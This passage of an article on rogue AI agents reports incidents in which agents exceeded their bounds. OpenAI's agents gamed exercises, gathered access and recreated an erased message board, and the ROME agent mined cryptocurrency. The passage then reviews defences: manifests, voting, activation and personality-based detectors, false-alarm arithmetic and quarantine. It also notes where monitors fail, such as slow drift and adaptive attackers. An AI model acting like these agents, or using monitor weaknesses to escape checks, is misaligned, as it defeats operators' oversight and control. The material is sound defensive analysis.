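None of the three incidents fits T13 well, because nobody had planted or compromised the agents. OpenAI's case comes closest, since its agents exploited shared infrastructure and influenced one another, but they created the multi-agent system themselves, whereas T13 describes a rogue agent that infiltrates an existing one.

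The attack had about 700 participants, so there was also no single bad agent to remove. The analysis identified eleven main coordinators, all of which had stopped by early July 12, and activity then fell sharply. However, many other agents stopped at the same time, so the drop does not show that removing the coordinators would have been enough.

ASI10 covers all three cases, but only loosely. Most of OpenAI's agents were still pursuing their goal of a passing score, but broke the rules about how to get one. OpenAI also found agents that had drifted from that goal. They had stopped working on their own exercises and were gathering access for the group. ROME's mining had no clear connection to its task, and Replit's agent may simply have made a mistake. An investigator can tell from the label that an agent exceeded its bounds, but not whether it cheated at its task, abandoned it or failed at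 it.

### What a collection of incidents can show

OWASP is collecting more evidence of this kind. Version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* links vulnerability records, vendors' advisories and breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. This improves on the previous year's edition, which catalogued plausible threats, because documented incidents show that the failures can happen.

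Vulnerability records suit some categories better than others because they describe software flaws, and an agent can misuse access it legitimately holds without any such flaw. Help Net Security describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use. The compromised version had nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours in March 2026. The incident shows how an agent could become compromised in the sense of T13, but the download count doesn't measure how many agents went rogue.

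Estimating how often agents go rogue also requires knowing how many ran without trouble. If two companies each report five incidents, but one ran 1,000 agents and the other ran a million, their rates are 0.5% and 0.0005%. Wang and colleagues do not say how many training episodes ROME completed without misconduct, and OWASP does not say how many coding sessions Replit's agent finished safely.

OpenAI's case includes more numbers, but they do not give a general rate either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the figure of more than 90% applies only to those that had found the board and stayed on it. The test conditions were also unusual, with impossible exercises, large computing budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran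 with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production.

Finally, collections include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Alibaba's team noticed ROME because the mining set off a firewall, and chose to publish what it found. A rogue agent that stayed within its permissions and hid its conduct well would be much less likely to appear in a collection.

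## Preventing, detecting and containing rogue agents

OWASP's main recommendations for T13 are in Playbook 6 of the threat catalogue, which lists measures for securing communication and trust between agents. Snyk's course recommends similar measures for ASI10, with more emphasis on drift. Both begin with limits on what any agent can do and end with how to respond to an agent that has already gone rogue.

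OWASP (2026) added to this guidance on September 2, 2026, when it announced Agent Control Standard. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, its guide for builders and defenders, followed on November 10. The guide covers more than Playbook 6, with advice on system design, access controls, runtime protection, supply chains and testing for both single agents and multi-agent systems.

### Limiting what an agent can do

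Under Playbook 6, each agent communicates only with the agents its role requires. The company divides tasks so that an attacker who controls one agent can't collect the privileges of several, and gives each agent a quota so that it can't flood the others with requests. Snyk recommends grouping agents into trust zones with explicit boundaries, so that the company can cut off one group without stopping the whole system.

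These limits work even if nobody has noticed a problem. But they can't remove the access an agent needs for its job. For example, a payment agent has to be able to make payments.

A behavioural manifest can narrow that access further. It is a signed statement of an agent's permitted purpose, tools and actions. For example, the payment agent's bank access might allow a transfer to any account, while its manifest allows only transfers to registered suppliers with a matching purchase order. The software that runs the agents checks each action against the manifest and rejects any that fall outside it. In Snyk's story of Indexer, the search agent that drifted, this check would have blocked documents from outside the approved collections, even though Indexer had permission to read them.

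Companies already use manifests, but mostly to list an agent's tools and capabilities so that other software can find and call it. Snyk describes adding intent to manifests as an emerging practice, and notes that most teams have never written such a specification for any system. Some purposes are also hard to specify. Indexer, for example, was supposed to rank documents, and a harmful ranking has the same form as a useful one.

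### Proving identity and proving good behaviour

Playbook 6 requires agents to authenticate and encrypt their messages. This stops impostors and tampering in transit, but not a compromised agent that signs messages with its own valid key.

The difference between identity and behaviour also explains why the guidance seems to contradict itself on attestation. In the T13 entry, OWASP states that cryptographic attestation mechanisms for language models "do not yet exist", while Snyk's controls for ASI10 include attestation. OWASP probably means that no cryptographic method can show that a language model will behave as intended. It can't mean that nobody can verify an agent's identity, because elsewhere in the catalogue it tells companies to require cryptographic identity verification for agents and to sign models and tools digitally.

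A signature can show that a model's file is the one the company approved, but the same file can produce a correct approval or a fraudulent one, depending on the instructions, documents and memories the agent reads. The signature would still be valid after the agent read a poisoned invoice, because the file would not have changed.

Snyk therefore separates identity attestation from what it calls behavioural attestation, or repeated checks that an agent is still working within its declared scope. These checks are closer to an audit than to a cryptographic proof, and they can cover only observed behaviour. For T13, OWASP recommends comparable substitutes for such a proof: controlled hosting, regular red teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and monitoring of the agent's inputs and outputs.

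### Requiring agreement

For high-risk actions, Playbook 6 requires several agents to agree. Suppose three agents decide on each payment by majority vote, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving a fraudulent one. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, almost three quarters lower than with a single agent.

If a shared cause makes all three fail together, the probability stays at 0.1 despite the two extra agents. An infectious backdoor is such a cause because its malicious logic passes from one voter to the next. Shared causes can also arise without an attacker, for example when the voters run on the same model or read the same misleading document.

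Even a partly shared cause of error removes much of the benefit of majority voting. Suppose something misleads all three agents in 5% of cases, their other errors are independent, and each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as with fully independent errors. Adding more agents would hardly help, since the majority's error rate can't fall below 5%.

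The company would gain more by making the voters different. One could check the purchase order, another could compare the bank account with the supplier register, and a person or an ordinary program could cast the third vote. Requiring all three to agree would be stricter, but a single rogue agent could then block every payment. The company also has to recognise which actions are high-risk. In the split-payment example, no single payment was large enough to trigger a vote.

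### Monitoring conduct

Playbook 6 lists patterns to look for, such as unexpected role changes, contradictory decisions in similar cases, and actions that one agent refused and another later approved. OWASP also suggests giving each agent a trust score and investigating sudden drops. This would help catch an agent that starts failing checks, but would help less with gradual drift. A newly subverted agent would also start with the good score it earned before the attack.

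Snyk recommends auditing the overall output of agents that decide what others see. In Indexer's case, the company could regularly search for its security policies to confirm that they still appear, and review a sample of the documents that Indexer ranked low. These checks would catch the missing advisories without anyone having to judge each ranking decision.

A company might also use watchdog agents to compare other agents with their manifests. Since a watchdog can itself drift, Snyk advises giving it a narrower task than the agents it monitors and no power except to raise an alert.

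Researchers have tested three quite different ways to detect a bad agent from its conduct or from signals inside its model.

#### Uncertainty as a warning

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) uses "rogue" for an agent whose errors, including hallucinations, derail a shared task. Unlike in OWASP's usage, a single unintentional error is enough, even if the agent has not been compromised or drifted from its purpose.

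In the main test, agents with different information had to identify a culprit among a group of suspects. At each turn, a small classifier estimated the agents' chance of success from the model's uncertainty, as indicated by how it spread its probability over possible answers. If the estimate was low, the game restarted.

In the two-agent version with ten suspects, allowing each agent's monitor one restart raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Qwen's rate rose from 59.8% to 70.1%, compared with 62.5% for the best baseline. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama with 14 suspects and up to two restarts per agent. Restarts made games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on average.

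Barbi and colleagues also used GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish and must avoid exhausting it. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock survived in 35% of games without the monitor and 55% with it. With only 20 test games, that is a difference of four games and could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, the stock survived every game with or without the monitor, but efficiency was higher with it, at 76.0% compared with 69.1%.

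The researchers reviewed 50 alarms from the detective game and found a hallucination in 48% of them. Another 28% involved repetition, a lost role or a failure to recall information, and about a quarter had no fault they could identify. The method therefore seems useful against confusion. However, a subverted agent could be quite certain about a harmful action, and the experiments did not include such an agent.

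#### Personality profiles and questioning

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed a malicious agent in a team of agents running on GPT-4o-mini and told it to undermine the task while appearing cooperative. It might promote a poor solution, change the question, present false information as accepted fact or waste time. The teams worked on 100 questions from each of six datasets and were arranged under a central coordinator, in layers or as equals.

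The damage was often large. In a team of equals, accuracy on the programming test HumanEval fell from 84% to 55% when the malicious agent introduced false information, and to 51% when it changed the question. With a central coordinator, false information reduced accuracy from 72% to 61%. Wasting time barely affected accuracy but made teams process much more text. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a team of equals processed 68% more.

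Adding agents did not reduce the malicious agent's effect. When a team of equals grew from three members to six, accuracy on HumanEval under the changed-question attack fell from 56% to 31%. Some of this drop may have come from the difficulty of coordinating a larger team, but it is another reason not to rely only on the number of agents when seeking agreement.

AgentXposed, a detector built by Xie and colleagues, scores each agent's messages on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty. It tracks changes in the scores and then asks follow-up questions adapted from a police interrogation technique. The researchers tested it on conversations from the general-knowledge task and measured its performance with F1. This score combines precision, the share of flagged agents that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious agents that are flagged.

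AgentXposed's F1 scores ranged from 64.75 to 80.52 out of 100, depending on the attack and the team's structure. Versions that replaced the HEXACO personality model with MBTI or the Big Five did worse in every setting, with highest scores of 73.55 and 71.52. HEXACO was therefore the best of the three models, but this comparison doesn't show that personality is a good basis for detection. Time-wasting was the hardest attack to detect, and in teams of equals AgentXposed missed almost half of the agents that used it.

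#### Signals inside the model

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, a system that monitors agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. AcMAS averages the activations from normal runs and flags an agent whose activations differ too much from that average. It can then push the agent's activations back towards normal and have the agent write its response again.

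The researchers tested AcMAS on five datasets covering hidden instructions, manipulated tools and poisoned memory, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. The main comparison used the open model gpt-oss-20b. They also tested detection on DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and accuracy stayed above 97%.

The baselines were four methods that analyse the network of messages between agents. When agents worked in fixed rounds, AcMAS reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1, while the best baseline, G-Safeguard, scored 0.69 to 0.74. When agents worked at their own pace, as they would in most companies, AcMAS scored 0.92 to 0.94 and no baseline scored above 0.46. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases.

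AcMAS needs access to a model's internals, so it doesn't work for a company that rents a closed model. It also has to learn what is normal for each kind of work, although about 50 clean examples were enough in the experiments. Xu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future research. Slow drift could also be a problem, because the fixed-round version updates its average from agents it has classified as normal.

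### The cost of false alarms

These experiments contained far more bad agents than a company would normally expect. When rogue agents are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 agent sessions are rogue. A detector that finds 90% of them raises 90 correct alerts. If it flags 2% of the 99,900 honest sessions, it also raises 1,998 false alerts. Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, or about 4.3%, are correct.

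If the company automatically quarantined every session that triggered an alert, it would interrupt about 22 legitimate sessions for each rogue one. This would be worthwhile only if stopping a rogue session prevented more than about 22 times the harm caused by interrupting a legitimate one. That may be true for an agent that makes large bank transfers, but probably not for one that sorts email.

The table also shows what would happen if the best rates that Xu and colleagues report held for whole sessions, and what a second check could achieve.

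| Detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, flags 2% of honest sessions | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Finds 95%, flags 4% of honest sessions (AcMAS at its best) | 95 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| First detector, then a second, independent check with the same rates | 81 | 40 | 67% |

AcMAS's precision was at least 0.93 in the experiments, but it would be only 0.023 here because rogue sessions are much rarer. With the second check, precision is much higher, but the system misses nine more rogue sessions. As with voting, the improvement depends on the checks making independent errors, and two detectors that read the same log may well make the same mistakes.

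A company can reasonably match its response to the strength of the evidence and the harm at stake. Playbook 6 supports this by recommending that companies reduce a suspicious agent's permissions until someone has reviewed the anomaly. After a first alert, the payment agent might continue to pay established suppliers while the company holds payments to new accounts. After a second, independent warning, the company could suspend all the agent's payments, and it would fully quarantine the agent if fraud were confirmed.

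Graduated responses still require human review. Reviewing the 2,088 alerts at five minutes each would take 174 hours. OWASP recommends sorting reviews by risk and automating low-risk decisions, partly because overloaded reviewers start approving things without reading them.

They also give a real rogue agent more time to act. Snyk argues for immediate quarantine, and Playbook 6 itself tells companies to restrict a flagged agent's network and system access at once. The case for acting quickly is strongest when an action is hard to reverse and the agent has no legitimate reason to take it. For example, a payment agent never needs to copy itself, so stopping it as soon as it tries would rarely interrupt legitimate work.

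### Quarantine and return

To quarantine an agent, a company cancels its tasks, revokes its credentials and cuts off its communication. Snyk recommends a central kill switch that can do this quickly. The company should also preserve the agent's memory, recent tool calls and current context, as well as a record of which other agents relied on it. Without this evidence, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent drifted or somebody compromised it.

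OWASP also tells companies to isolate the agent's communication history, and Barbi and colleagues' experiments suggest why. When they made only the agent that had triggered the alarm repeat its step, and left the conversation in place, Qwen's success rate was 56.6%, slightly lower than with no intervention. The other agents could presumably still read the earlier errors.

Removing an agent can also break the work that depended on it. Xie and colleagues compared removing a suspect agent with reminding it of its role and task. Removal raised accuracy on knowledge and arithmetic questions by around ten points in several settings, but reduced it on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, under all three team structures. Reminders raised HumanEval accuracy by two to four points, perhaps because the team kept all its members.

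Xu and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on a task that five specialised agents had to complete together. When they isolated the agents that AcMAS flagged, the team finished 68% of its tasks, compared with 98% when AcMAS corrected them instead. These figures count any final output, right or wrong, but Xu and colleagues also report that correction restored nearly all the lost performance on three datasets where answers were scored. Correction is attractive for an agent that is hard to replace, but it leaves a suspect agent in place with its access. A company could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping a clean replacement ready for each essential role.

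Playbook 6 also tells companies to watch for a blocked agent that tries to rejoin under another identity. Blocking its old name or key won't help if it can get new ones, so the company should control who can create agents and issue credentials, and compare new agents' behavior with the records from the quarantine. The same behavior can also reappear without the original agent, as when OpenAI's agents set up a new message board after the company had erased an earlier one.

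Snyk recommends fresh attestation, a review of the agent's AI bill of materials (an inventory of its models, libraries and tools) and human approval before an agent is reinstated. The first two checks would show that the agent is running the right software with sound components, but they could miss a malicious instruction in its memory. The company should therefore also restore the memory to a version from before the incident, as OWASP recommends for poisoned memory in another playbook. If the payment agent had drifted, it would also need a clearer manifest before returning to work. If somebody had compromised it, the company would first have to find and close the route they used.
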